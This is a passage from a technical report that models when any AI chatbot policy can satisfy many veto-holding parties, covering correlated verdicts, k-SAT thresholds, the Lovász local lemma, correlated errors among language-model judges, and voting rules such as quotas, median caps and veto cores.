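| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 9.4 |

The expected number of policies that satisfy every veto holder stays above one until there are about 9.4 million veto holders, even though the correlation between any two holders' verdicts is only 1/11. Two holders both accept a random policy with probability 9/11, or 81.8%, compared with 81% if their verdicts were independent.

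Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied the same effect in computer programs. Engineers sometimes run several independently written versions of a program and take the majority output. Some inputs are hard for every programmer, so the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. The chance that two versions both fail exceeds the product of their separate chances by the variance of difficulty across inputs, so failures are independent only if all inputs are equally difficult. This correlation reduces the benefit of running several versions, but it helps a developer who needs every veto holder to accept a policy, because the acceptances also tend to coincide.

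Any one policy's chance of survival falls exponentially, as qⁿ. But the worst policies drop out first, so each new veto holder rejects a smaller share of those that remain. The first veto holder rejects 10% of the list. After 90 have voted, the next rejects 1% of the remaining policies, and after 990, the next rejects 0.1%. The average chance of survival across the list therefore falls as a power of n.

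*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows when this happens. The paper is about language models that get many attempts at a problem, but failing every attempt is mathematically the same as surviving every veto. If r = 1 − q is a policy's rejection probability, the average chance of surviving n vetoes falls as n^(−b) when the density of r near zero behaves like r^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then. For Beta(9,1), that density is close to 9, so b = 1. Beta(18,2) also has an average q of 0.9, but its density near r = 0 shrinks in proportion to r, so b = 2.

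So the answer depends almost entirely on how many policies there are that almost no veto holder would reject. The distributions in the table all have an average of 0.9.

| Distribution of q across policies | Highest possible q | Break-even number of veto holders |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9 | 0.9 | 132 |
| 0.99 × Beta(10,1) | 0.99 | 928 |
| 0.999 × Beta(9.09,1) | 0.999 | 7,190 |
| Beta(18,2) | 1 | 18,900 |
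| Beta(9,1) | 1 | 9.4 million |

A ceiling of 0.99 means each veto holder has at least a 1% chance of rejecting even the best policy, for private reasons. The chance of survival is then 0.99ⁿ × 10/(10 + n), and the exponential factor eventually dominates. Schaeffer and colleagues derive the same form, an exponential divided by n, for a distribution that stops short of the endpoint. A ceiling below 1 seems likely in practice, since people also object for reasons unrelated to a policy's quality, such as a quarrel with the developer. The figure of 9.4 million is therefore not a forecast, since it assumes a policy that only about one veto holder in several million would reject.

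With a dozen veto holders, the ceiling hardly matters. If q is always 0.9, 28% of the list survives, and under the other distributions in the table, between 37% and 43% does.

### Stricter veto holders

The same spread has almost no effect when the veto holders differ and the policies don't. Let each veto holder i have a personal acceptance probability pᵢ, drawn from Beta(9,1), and accept each policy independently with that probability. Every policy then has the same chance of surviving, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the logarithms of the pᵢ, which average −1/9, or −0.111. If every pᵢ were 0.9, they would average −0.105. The typical break-even number is therefore

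n* = ln M / (1/9) = 9 × 13.86 ≈ 125

which is slightly below 132. This is an instance of *Jensen's inequality*: for a concave function such as the logarithm, the average of the function's values is at most its value at the average. Two veto holders with acceptance probabilities of 0.8 and 1 have an average of 0.9, but together they accept 80% of the list, compared with 81% for two who each accept 90%.

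Groups also differ by chance. The break-even number has a standard deviation of about 11, so it often falls between 114 and 136. Averaged over all possible groups, the expected number of safe policies is still M × 0.9ⁿ, because a few unusually lenient groups leave very many. A developer who relied on that average would expect to break even at 132, but the typical group breaks even at 125.

Variation among policies helps far more than variation among veto holders because the developer can choose the policy but not the veto holders. One excellent policy is enough to keep the safe set non-empty, whereas an exceptionally lenient veto holder only avoids shrinking it. The strictest veto holders matter most. Under Beta(9,1), only one in 512 accepts less than half the list. If instead one in a hundred rejected everything, the chance that at least one policy satisfied all of a hundred veto holders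 would be at most 37%, however good the policies were.

### Opposed interests

The average acceptance probability is 0.9 if eight of ten veto holders accept every policy and the other two each accept half of the list. If those two decide independently, a quarter of the list, or 262,144 policies, satisfies all ten. If one of them requires the hospital to store transcripts and the other forbids it, no policy satisfies both.

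Two veto holders who each accept 90% of the policies on a list can't together reject every policy, because both accept at least 80% of the list. With milder opposition, the outcome depends on how many veto holders are on each side, much as ideological distance between parties matters in a legislature.

Suppose half of the policies favour patients who want answers and half favour caution, and each veto holder belongs to one of two matching camps. Veto holders accept every policy on their own side and each policy on the other side with probability 0.8, so each still accepts 90% of the list on average.

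| Split of veto holders between the camps | Break-even number of veto holders |
|---|---|
| All in one camp | none: half the list always survives |
| 90% and 10% | 590 |
| 50% and 50% | 124 |

When veto holders split evenly into two camps, two members of the same camp agree more often than chance and two members of different camps agree less often by the same amount, so the average correlation over all pairs is close to zero. An analyst who calculated only this average would wrongly conclude that the veto holders were independent.

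### When everyone favours the same direction

Opposition can't arise if all veto holders want each design choice to go the same way. To state this exactly, label the settings so that "yes" is always the favoured one. An acceptable set is *upward closed* if changing a "no" to a "yes" never makes an acceptable policy unacceptable. In 1960, Theodore Harris proved that if two acceptable sets A and B are upward closed, and a policy's design choices are random and independent of one another, then

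P(A ∩ B) ≥ P(A) × P(B)

This is the *Harris inequality*. Cees Fortuin, Pieter Kasteleyn and Jean Ginibre later proved a more general version, the FKG inequality, which also covers some dependent choices. If a policy satisfies one party, its settings are more likely to be "yes", which makes it more likely to satisfy the other party too. The intersection of upward-closed sets is also upward closed, so for any number of parties, the share of policies that all of them accept is at least the product of the shares that each accepts.

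Let the favoured settings for the hospital's three design choices be no dose answers, stored transcripts and a pharmacist on call. The regulator requires either stored transcripts or no dose answers, and suppose an insurer requires either stored transcripts or a pharmacist on call. Each accepts six of the eight policies. Five policies, or 62.5%, satisfy both, which is more than the 56.25% expected if their decisions were independent.

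Suppose the insurer is replaced by the data protection officer, who requires no dose answers or no transcripts. The officer also accepts six of the eight policies, but only four of the eight, or 50%, are acceptable to both the officer and the regulator. The inequality fails because the officer considers transcripts a harm, while the regulator counts them as a safeguard.

For ten aligned parties who each accept 90% of the million policies, the inequality guarantees at least 366,000 safe ones. One of these sets every choice to "yes", which may produce a chatbot that declines every question, but the developer has many others to choose from.

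A limited budget can create a conflict even if nobody dislikes any safeguard. If the hospital can afford at most ten of twenty safeguards, and each of eleven veto holders insists on a different one, no affordable policy satisfies them all. Design choices among the affordable policies are not independent, because paying for one safeguard leaves less money for the rest.

Partial agreement about directions helps surprisingly little until it is nearly complete. Larsson and Markström (2019), in *Biased random k-SAT*, studied random clauses in which each named setting goes against the common direction with probability r, where r = 1/2 is the usual random model. For two-way clauses they proved that the threshold is exactly

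1/(4r(1 − r))

clauses per design choice. With 100 design choices and ten clauses from each veto holder, this puts the threshold at 10 veto holders for r = 50%, about 10.4 for r = 40%, 28 for r = 10% and 253 for r = 1%. A 60–40 lean towards caution therefore gains the developer almost nothing.

A strong lean raises the threshold more for longer clauses. Larsson and Markström showed that as r approaches zero, the threshold grows like r^(1−k), so halving r roughly quadruples it for three-way clauses. Their lower bound for three-way clauses at r = 1% is about 283 clauses per design choice, compared with a predicted threshold of 4.267 at r = 50%.

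### The effective number of veto holders

A veto holder who always copies another rules out no additional policies, so the two should count as one party. If 132 veto holders form 44 groups of three and each group votes as one, there are only 44 separate vetoes, and the expected number of safe policies is about 10,000 instead of one.

The same idea covers partial agreement. Let s be the share of policies that all n veto holders accept, and p their average acceptance probability. The *effective number* of veto holders is the number of independent ones who would leave the same share:

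n_eff = ln s / ln p

Under the Beta(9,1) distribution of merit, 132 veto holders are as likely to all accept a policy as 26 independent ones, and a thousand are as likely to as 45. When only their strictness varies, 125 are equivalent to 132 independent ones. The two who disagree about transcripts can never accept the same policy. The equivalent number of independent veto holders is then infinite, because any finite number would have some chance of all accepting.

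Statisticians usually calculate an effective number from correlations, with Leslie Kish's formula:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the formula counts the nine models as 2.18 independent ones. A second method, based on the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations, gave 2.16.

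All nine models were right on 29% of the pairs and all nine were wrong on 5.1%. If the models were independent, all nine would be right on only about 3%. If a correct answer stands for accepting a policy, the models count as 3.2 veto holders under the definition based on s, which is more than Kish's formula gives. Kohli measured a pair's difficulty by how much humans disagreed about it, but this explained little of the dependence among the models. Even when the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time, so a developer who uses AI reviewers as vetoes shouldn't treat nine approvals as nine separate checks.

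A near-copy of an existing judge adds especially little independent information. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations amounts to about 2.6 independent votes. The average error correlation was 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt for the same model adds less than a model from another family. But using different families does not guarantee independence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and model family, prompt style and training seed did not fully explain the errors they shared.

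Kish's formula measures the information in an average of votes, so it is a poor guide to vetoes. With ρ = 1/11, the effective number it gives never exceeds 11, however many veto holders there are. Under the Beta(9,1) distribution, only 6.4% of the list survives 132 vetoes, and the share keeps falling as more are added. An effective number of 11 would imply that about 31% survives any number of vetoes.

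No formula that uses only p and ρ could do better. If 77% of policies have an acceptance probability of 0.95 and the rest about 0.74, the average is still 0.9 and the correlation between two veto holders is still 1/11, as with Beta(9,1). But n* is 265 instead of 9.4 million. Eckhardt and Lee likewise doubted that a single coefficient could describe how programs fail together, and kept the whole distribution of difficulty in their model.

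### Data that would tell the causes apart

To find out which kind of dependence is present, researchers need the same veto holders to judge the same policies. With 100 veto holders and 1,000 policies, each cause would leave a different mark on the table of verdicts:

- **Shared merit.** With q drawn from Beta(9,1), about 83 policies would satisfy all 100 veto holders. Independence predicts practically none.
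- **Strictness.** The veto holders' acceptance rates would differ by about nine percentage points, as measured by the standard deviation, or almost ten times what chance alone would produce.
- **Opposed interests.** Some pairs of veto holders would agree less often than their separate acceptance rates predict, as members of the two camps do.

These causes can occur together, and *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) presents a model with a term for each. Birdwatch was a Twitter programme in which users wrote notes on misleading posts and rated one another's notes as helpful or unhelpful. The model predicts a rating by adding the overall average, the rater's leniency, the note's own helpfulness and a term for how well the note matches the rater's viewpoint. Leniency is the reverse of strictness, helpfulness corresponds to shared merit, and the viewpoint term corresponds to opposed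 interests.

The Birdwatch table had 7,544 raters and 15,368 notes, but raters had filled in only about 0.14% of it. They also chose which notes to rate, and earlier research suggested that they tended to pick notes from an opposing political perspective. This can make a partisan rater look strict. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the algorithm on simulated data and found it highly sensitive to raters' biases. Having all veto holders judge an assigned list of policies would avoid self-selection.

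Existing ratings of AI systems come close to the necessary data in some respects. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) covers 1,761 AI responses, and raters disagreed in 85.3% of comparisons. But each response had only about three raters and each rater scored about five responses, too few to tell a strict rater from one who happened to see bad responses.

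*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes 31,980 harm ratings of 1,000 prompt-image pairs by raters from 30 demographic groups. On average, each group rated 936 pairs, so a table with groups as veto holders would be about 94% full. However, most cells would contain only one person's rating, which can't represent the whole group.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a safety dataset with 123 raters for each item. Their agreement is 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is low, but the Beta(9,1) model would produce even less for yes-or-no verdicts, 0.09. Agreement can therefore be low even when there is enough shared merit to raise n* enormously. Demographic traits predicted the safety ratings only weakly, so an analyst would have to look for camps in the verdicts.

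Even 123 raters are too few to show whether acceptance has a ceiling. A policy with q = 0.999 would satisfy all of them 88% of the time, and would then look the same as one that nobody would ever reject. The raters also held no vetoes, and they judged single outputs, whereas a policy governs everything a system produces.

Copying is harder to detect than disagreement, because two parties with the same views can produce identical verdicts without talking. Lee and Cantwell (2024), in *Valence and interactions in judicial voting*, tried to separate copying from shared views in votes of the US Supreme Court. Their model includes the merits that all the justices see in a case, each justice's own leaning, and the justices' influence on one another. The 922 votes of the court that sat from 1994 to 2005 favoured the full model over versions without influence or without leanings.

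They also tested the method on artificial datasets of 500 cases each. It identified the correct model for all 200 datasets generated by the two simpler models and for 71 of the 100 generated by the full model. When it was wrong, it chose a simpler model, so it is more likely to miss influence or leanings than to detect them where none exist.

Few groups of veto holders will decide 500 AI policies. A developer could instead ask each party for a private verdict before they confer, and again afterwards. Agreement that appears only in the second round would suggest that some parties influenced others. Such influence matters if the leading party later changes its mind, because parties that copied it may follow, while those that reached the same view independently have no reason to.

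## Requirements that overlap little

In random k-SAT, any requirement can involve any design choice, and enough requirements always rule out every safe policy. But if each requirement shares design choices with only a few others, a theorem called the *Lovász local lemma* can guarantee that a safe policy exists, however many requirements and veto holders there are.

### The local lemma

In a random policy, a fair coin toss sets each design choice to "yes" or "no". *The Repulsive Lattice Gas, the Independent-Set Polynomial, and the Lovász Local Lemma* (Scott and Sokal, 2003) places the lemma between two easy cases. If the requirements may depend on one another in any way, a policy that satisfies them all is guaranteed to exist only when their violation probabilities add up to less than one. A random policy violates a ten-way clause, which forbids one combination of ten choices, with probability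 1/1024, so this guarantee covers at most 1,023 such clauses. If no two requirements share a design choice, any number of them can be satisfied together, provided each can be satisfied alone.

Two requirements *overlap* if they have a design choice in common. Paul Erdős and László Lovász published the lemma in 1975, and Sason (2026), in *The Lovász Local Lemma*, gives its standard modern form. If each requirement overlaps at most D others and

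e × q × (D + 1) ≤ 1

where e is about 2.718, then some policy meets every requirement. The total number of requirements doesn't appear in the condition. For ten-way clauses, 1024/e is about 376.7, so each clause may overlap up to 375 others.

The proof shows that a random policy violates a given requirement R with probability at most 1/(D + 1), even if we know that it meets any group of the others. We can split that group into requirements that overlap R and requirements that don't. If we know only that the policy meets the ones that don't overlap R, the probability of violating R is still at most q. Knowing that it also meets the overlapping ones can raise that probability by at most a factor of one divided by the chance that it meets them. By the same claim for smaller groups, the policy meets each overlapping requirement with probability at least 1 − 1/(D + 1), given that it meets the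 earlier ones. There are at most D of them, so it meets them all with probability at least (1 − 1/(D + 1))^D, which is more than 1/e. The probability of violating R is therefore at most eq, which the condition keeps at or below 1/(D + 1).

Adding m requirements one at a time then shows that a random policy meets them all with probability at least (D/(D + 1))^m, which is positive but may be tiny.

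### A hospital with 200 departments

Suppose a hospital has 200 departments in a ring, each handing patients over to the next. Each department has 50 design choices and adds 100 ten-way clauses, which may involve its own choices and the next department's. A clause can overlap at most 299 others, 99 from its own department and 200 from the departments on either side. The hospital therefore passes the test and has a safe policy.

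This hospital fits neither easy case, because the violation probabilities of its 20,000 clauses add up to 19.5, and the departments can't settle their choices separately when each shares some with its neighbours. Doubling the ring to 400 departments would double the number of veto holders, but each clause would still overlap with the same number of others.

But the number of veto holders can keep growing only if the number of design choices grows too. Ten-way clauses pass the test if no design choice appears in more than 37 of them, so 100 design choices allow up to 370 clauses, or 37 veto holders with ten clauses each. If the clauses were random, safe policies would exist for up to about 7,100 veto holders. The local lemma allows far fewer because it covers the worst possible list, including one that hostile veto holders write together. A list that fails the test may still allow many safe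 policies.

The lemma is also of little use for short requirements. For it to apply, a three-way clause can overlap at most one other, and a two-way clause none. Flat demands such as "store no transcripts" are also a problem. The developer can fix those settings first, but this may remove options from other clauses. A ten-way clause that loses two options becomes an eight-way clause, which can overlap only 93 others.

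### One requirement on total risk

Suppose a regulator now caps the number of design choices set to "yes", as a crude measure of the system's total risk. The cap depends on all 10,000 choices, so it overlaps all 20,000 clauses. With D = 20,000, the test is passed only if a random policy violates each requirement with probability below about 1 in 54,000, and the probability for the ten-way clauses is higher than that.

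A more general version of the lemma treats requirements individually. It gives each requirement R a number x_R between 0 and 1, and demands that

P(a random policy violates R) ≤ x_R × the product of (1 − x_T) over all requirements T that overlap R

For the 200 departments, this version allows the cap only if a random policy exceeds it with probability below about 2 in 10^16. A random policy has about 5,000 "yes" settings, with a standard deviation of 50. A cap of 5,500 easily meets this condition, but a cap of 5,000 is far too strict because half of all random policies exceed it.

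The lemma has to be this conservative because very few policies meet all 20,000 clauses. If the clauses were independent, about three policies in a billion would. A requirement that depends on every design choice could reject exactly those policies and accept all the rest, which would leave the safe set empty even though the requirement rejects very few policies.

A cap can conflict even with requirements that don't overlap at all, as when the hospital could afford only ten safeguards and eleven veto holders each insisted on a different one.

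### Finding the policy

A developer can know that a safe policy exists without knowing which policy it is. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), Joel Spencer said the lemma can prove that a haystack contains a needle. In the 200-department hospital, the formula for m requirements guarantees only that a random policy is safe with probability at least 10^−29.

Moser and Tardos (2009), in *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma*, proved that a very simple algorithm finds a safe policy:

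1. Set every design choice at random.
2. If the policy violates any requirements, pick one of them and redraw all the design choices it names.
3. Repeat step 2 until the policy meets every requirement.

Each redraw can break other requirements, but under the lemma's condition the expected number of redraws before the process ends is at most the number of requirements divided by D. For the 200 departments, this bound is about 67, compared with the roughly 20 clauses that the first random policy violates on average.

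The proof traces each redraw back to earlier redraws of overlapping requirements, which may have caused the violation. These redraws form a tree. A given tree of s redraws has probability at most q^s, because it can occur only if s separate sets of random settings each violated a requirement. There are at most about (e(D + 1))^s possible trees of this size, so when eq(D + 1) is below one, long chains of redraws are exponentially unlikely.

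Earlier efficient methods worked only with much less overlap. For a closely related colouring problem, József Beck's 1991 method allowed roughly 2^(k/48) overlaps. Later improvements raised this to 2^(k/2), and Moser then found a method that allowed about (2^k)/32. Moser and Tardos then reached the lemma's limit. They also showed that requirements that don't overlap can be repaired at the same time. If the condition has a little slack, the expected number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of requirements.

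*Dynamic Construction of the Lovász Local Lemma* (Haeupler, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same kind of repair still works when the list of clauses keeps changing. This holds even if an adversary who knows the algorithm's random numbers adds and removes clauses after seeing the current policy. If every clause always overlaps slightly fewer than 2^k/e − 1 others, the average work per change is proportional to Dk², apart from logarithmic factors.

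Estimating how many safe policies exist requires much less overlap than finding one. *A General Counting and Sampling Lovász Local Lemma* (Jain, Mizgerd and Pham, 2026) describes an earlier method that efficiently estimates the share of policies that are safe if 4eq(D + 1)² is at most one. For ten-way clauses, D can then be no more than 8, compared with 375 for finding a safe policy. Jain and colleagues prove that an efficient sampler also exists when qD² is below a fixed constant. Known hardness results imply that only the constant can be improved, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

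### How far the condition can be relaxed

James Shearer found the exact limit for anyone who knows only q and D. For D of at least 2, a safe policy is certain if q is below

(D − 1)^(D−1) / D^D

and not in general if q is above it. With q = 1/1024, this allows 377 overlaps instead of 375. As D grows, the limit approaches 1/(eD), so no better constant than e is possible.

Shearer also found the limit on violation probabilities for any pattern of overlaps. The calculation starts with 1, subtracts each requirement's violation probability, adds the product of the probabilities for every pair that doesn't overlap, subtracts the product for every triple in which no two overlap, and so on. A safe policy is certain to exist if the result is positive for the full list of requirements and for every smaller list drawn from it. For two overlapping requirements that each have violation probability q,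 the result is 1 − 2q, so q must be below 1/2. For four requirements in a ring, each overlapping only its two neighbors, the result is 1 − 4q + 2q², so q must be below about 0.29.

*Computing the Independence Polynomial* (2016) explains that beyond the limit, some set of events with the same probabilities and overlaps rules out every outcome. In the worst arrangement, no policy violates two overlapping requirements at once, so the rejections cover as many policies as possible. This happened with the ten veto holders who each rejected a different tenth of the list and so together rejected every policy.

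When requirements overlap because they share design choices, that worst arrangement isn't always possible. *Quantum Lovász Local Lemma* (2018) reports that Shearer's limit is exact when the overlaps form a tree, but too strict when they contain a ring of four or more requirements in which only neighbors overlap. Sason adds that the Moser–Tardos algorithm works efficiently up to Shearer's limit, and in some of these cases beyond it.

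The developer can allow more overlap by considering which settings the clauses require. If two clauses require the same setting, satisfying one makes the other more likely to hold, as in the Harris inequality. Only clauses that require opposite settings conflict, and the *lopsided* local lemma counts only these harmful overlaps. Gebauer, Szabó and Tardos (2010) used it in *The Local Lemma is asymptotically tight for SAT* to raise the number of ten-way clauses in which a design choice may appear from 37 to 68.

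The proof sets each choice with a biased coin. Surprisingly, the more clauses require "yes" on a choice, the less often its coin gives "yes". A clause that requires the more popular setting conflicts with few others on that choice, so it can tolerate a higher chance of violation. The coin favors the less popular setting because clauses that require it conflict with many others and need a lower chance of violation.

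Gebauer and colleagues also constructed conflicting lists showing that their limit is nearly the best possible for long clauses. If each design choice appears in at most three three-way clauses, a safe policy always exists. If a choice may appear in four, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as k-SAT in general. Every longer clause length also has a limit up to which a safe policy always exists and past which the decision is NP-complete, but the exact limit is often unknown. For nine-way clauses, it lies between 37 and 51 appearances per choice.

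### Other ways to guarantee a safe policy

The limit for three-way clauses comes from a matching argument. If the developer can assign each clause a different design choice from among those it contains, then setting each choice to satisfy its clause satisfies them all. By Philip Hall's theorem, such an assignment exists if every group of clauses contains at least as many different choices as clauses. This condition holds when each choice appears in at most three three-way clauses, because any g clauses contain 3g mentions of choices and therefore at least g different choices. Michael Tarsi observed that if removing any one clause would resolve a conflict, the conflict has more clauses than choices. The hospital's original conflict, for example, had four clauses and three choices.

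The argument also covers *tree-like* lists. A list is tree-like if the lines connecting each clause to the design choices it names form no loops. The developer can set one choice freely and work outwards from it. If every clause names at least two choices, each new clause has a choice that is still open and can be set to satisfy it. The original regulator and data protection officer created a loop because their clauses shared two choices.

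A known policy that everyone accepts gives the simplest guarantee that the safe set is not empty. If all parties promise to make only demands that the hospital's current chatbot meets, the safe set always contains that chatbot.

Researchers who test search algorithms create problems with a *planted* solution in much the same way. As *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) explains, they often choose a policy first and discard every random clause that it fails. With 100 design choices and 1,000 three-way clauses, almost certainly no policy satisfies an ordinary random list. The chosen policy always satisfies a planted list, but few others do. Starting from that policy, the developer could change an average of only 1.4 of the 100 choices individually without violating a clause. A promise to protect the current chatbot may therefore leave the hospital with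 that chatbot and almost no way to improve it.

A planted policy can be hard to find. Discarding clauses leaves clues. In three-way clauses, the planted setting accounts for four sevenths of the mentions of each choice, so counting mentions helps. But clauses drawn in other ways can hide the policy better. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2013) reports that, for some of these, about N log N clauses are enough to identify the policy, but the best known efficient methods need about N^(k/2), where N is the number of design choices and k is the number in each clause. With 10,000 design choices and four-way clauses, roughly 100,000 clauses are enough to identify the policy, but the efficient methods need roughly 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

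### When the answer is easy but may be no

Some structures let the developer decide quickly whether a safe policy exists, but don't guarantee that one does. A *Horn clause* contains at most one "yes" setting. It can express rules such as "if the chatbot answers dose questions, it must store the transcripts" or "it must not do both". Three of the hospital's four original clauses are Horn clauses. The patients' clause isn't, because it requires dose answers or a pharmacist on call, which are two "yes" settings.

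An algorithm can check whether any policy satisfies a list of Horn clauses by starting with every choice at "no" and changing a choice to "yes" only when a clause forces it. Each choice changes at most once, so this is fast even for very long lists. The final policy is safe if it meets every clause. Otherwise, no safe policy exists, because every change was forced.

Suppose the patients' representative returns to the original demand for dose answers. That demand is a Horn clause with a single option, so it forces dose answers. The regulator's clause then forces stored transcripts, which the data protection officer's clause forbids. After two changes, the developer knows that the safe set is empty.

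Tree-like lists also lose their guarantee if they include flat demands. If the officer now forbids transcripts outright, the three requirements form a chain with no loops. Working from the officer's end, the developer finds that without transcripts the regulator's clause rules out dose answers, so the patients' demand fails. The same method quickly decides whether any tree-like list can be satisfied if each requirement names only a few choices, because each step only has to pass on which settings remain possible.

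It is easy to decide whether any policy satisfies a list of two-way clauses or a list of odd-or-even equations, even when the list contains many loops. But as random requirements are added, both kinds of list stop having safe policies far earlier than lists of three-way clauses, which are much harder to decide.

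## Rules that weaken the veto

A developer whose safe set is empty can look for new policies or ask the parties to relax their requirements. The parties can also agree in advance on a rule under which a single rejection doesn't block a policy. This can make a usable policy far more likely, but some parties may then be subject to a policy they reject.

### Quotas

Under a quota θ, a policy passes if at least a share θ of the n parties accept it, so unanimity is a quota of 100%. The calculation below is this report's own and assumes, as in the model of independent vetoes, that each party accepts each policy with probability p.

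The probability that exactly θn parties accept a given policy is

C(n, θn) × p^(θn) × (1 − p)^((1−θ)n)

For large n, the number of ways to choose the accepting parties, C(n, θn), grows like e^(nH), with H = −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ). Combining the exponents turns the whole expression into e^(−nD), where

D = θ ln(θ/p) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − p))

D is the *relative entropy* of θ against p, and it measures how unlikely an acceptance rate of θ is when the true rate is p. If θ is above p, larger majorities are rarer still, and including them changes the probability by only a constant factor. To leading order, the expected number of policies that pass is therefore M e^(−nD), which falls to one at

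n* = ln M / D

At θ = 1, D is ln(1/p), which gives the break-even number for unanimity. For a million policies (M = 2^20) and p = 0.9, the results are:

| Quota | Break-even number of parties |
|---|---|
| 100% | 132 |
| 99% | 194 |
| 98% | 270 |
| 95% | 830 |
| 92% | 5,850 |
| 90% or less | no limit |

The limit disappears at a quota of 90% because the share of parties who accept a policy settles near 90% as the number of parties grows. About half of the policies on the list pass at that quota, however many parties there are, and nearly all of them pass at a lower one.

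The formula leaves out factors that matter for moderate n. An exact count for the 95% quota puts the break-even point near 700. With fewer than 20 parties, rounding makes a 95% quota require everyone's acceptance. The hospital's four veto holders would need a quota of 75% or less to gain anything.

Quotas help most when objections follow a pattern. When ten veto holders each objected to a different hosting company, every policy had exactly one objector, so none passed under unanimity. All of them would pass under a 90% quota. A quota also keeps the occasional party that rejects everything from blocking every policy. If some policies are better for everyone, with acceptance probabilities drawn from Beta(9,1), about 37% of policies have an acceptance probability above 0.95. Roughly that share passes a 95% quota, however many parties join.

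Dong and colleagues proved that quotas are the only rules with four properties: the verdict on an option depends only on attitudes to that option, parties count equally, options that everyone values equally get the same verdict, and an extra approval never hurts. This simplicity means that a quota can't distinguish scattered, mild objections from those of a close-knit minority that considers the option one of the worst available.

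### Median limits

If every party sets a ceiling on the same quantity, unanimity means adopting the strictest ceiling. Suppose five parties would cap harmful replies at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 1%. Under unanimity the cap is 0.1%, and the strictest party could lower it to zero, which may rule out every chatbot. Under a median rule the cap is 0.5%, and the strictest party can't lower it by asking for a stricter one.

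Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, suggest using median-based procedures to decide what a system must achieve before anyone may deploy it, because medians limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting. They propose this as one way to give the public control over AI development, but don't test it.

A median cap satisfies at least half of the parties on one measure, but a policy that meets several median caps may satisfy far fewer. Here is a constructed example with three parties:

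| Party | Harmful replies | Refusals | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9% | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2% | 3 |
| 3 | 1% | 9% | 1 |
| Median | 0.5% | 9% | 3 |

A chatbot that reaches all three median caps is unacceptable to every party, because each party's cap is stricter than the median on one measure. The median caps can also conflict with one another, as the parties' own caps can. Bachmann and colleagues call choosing the measures and their limits together an open problem, and know of no earlier work on it.

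### Moulin's limit

A rule can protect minorities by guaranteeing each group the power to exclude some options, whatever the other parties do. According to Dong and colleagues, Hervé Moulin showed in 1981 that if at least one option must always remain, a group of s out of n parties can be guaranteed the power to exclude at most a share s/n of the options.

The reason is easiest to see for single parties. If each of n parties could exclude more than 1/n of the list, together they could exclude all of it by picking different parts.

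This is much less than parties want in the random model. With 132 parties and a million policies, each party can be guaranteed a veto over about 7,900 policies, but at p = 0.9 it rejects about 105,000. It would have to use its veto on the worst thirteenth of the policies it rejects and rely on other parties to oppose the rest.

### Two veto cores

Dong and colleagues turn Moulin's idea into a rule called the *Disapproval Veto Core*. Each party ranks the options and marks those it accepts. A group of s out of n parties blocks an option if none of them accepts it and they all agree that more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the options are better. With 100 parties, a single party can therefore block an option only if it prefers more than 99% of the options to it. A group of twenty must agree that more than 80% are better.

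The paper shows that the rule is equivalent to a game in which each party has a budget just too small to block 1/n of the list. Parties can pool their budgets, but no party may help block an option it accepts. Because the combined budgets are too small to block the whole list, the Disapproval Veto Core always contains at least one option, though it may contain options that no party accepts.

Doubling every budget would let any majority block whatever it rejects, but would also double the power of every small group. The *Approval-Weighted Veto Core* avoids this by comparing the size of a group with the number of parties who accept the option. A group of s parties blocks an option that a parties accept if none of the s accepts it and s/a is greater than the share of the list that they don't all prefer to it. When everyone outside the group accepts the option, a is n − s, so the group's guaranteed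 power is s/(n − s). For 100 parties, the three rules compare as follows:

| Size of group | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core | Doubled budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 20 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 40 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns exceed Moulin's limit, so both of those rules can return an empty set. With the hospital's original three policies, each veto holder rejects one policy and prefers the other two, which make up two thirds of the list. The Disapproval Veto Core requires more than two thirds, so nobody can block a policy and all three pass. Under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, one objector against two supporters gives 1/2, which is more than the remaining third of the list, so all three policies fail, as they did under unanimity.

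### Experiments on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested these rules on 1,048 elections from five sources. In CoVal, people ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could flag any of them as unacceptable. The political elections came from voter surveys. For kidney allocation, they used 301 people's stated priorities to calculate which of 100 invented patients each person would approve. For the Moral Machine, a survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars, they treated 137 countries as voters and 100 randomly drawn sets of moral priorities as options. They also generated 600 artificial elections with 50 voters and five options each.

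| Source | Elections | Some option acceptable to all | Disapproval Veto Core keeps an option that fewer than half accept | Majority rule keeps an option that a minority could block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 175 | 52 | 50 |
| Artificial | 600 | 0 | 347 | 115 |
| Political | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 0 | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

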